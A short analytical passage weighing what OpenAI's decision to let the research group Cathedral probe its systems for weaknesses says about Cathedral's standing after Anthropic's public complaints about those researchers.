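The partnership improved Cathedral's standing. OpenAI, a leading AI developer, was willing to let Cathedral's researchers look for weaknesses in its systems even after hearing Anthropic's public complaints about those researchers. This suggests confidence in Cathedral's skill and, to some extent, its conduct. It is weak evidence about whether the complaints were justified, because OpenAI competes with Anthropic and is not known to have seen Anthropic's logs or the report Cathedral filed.
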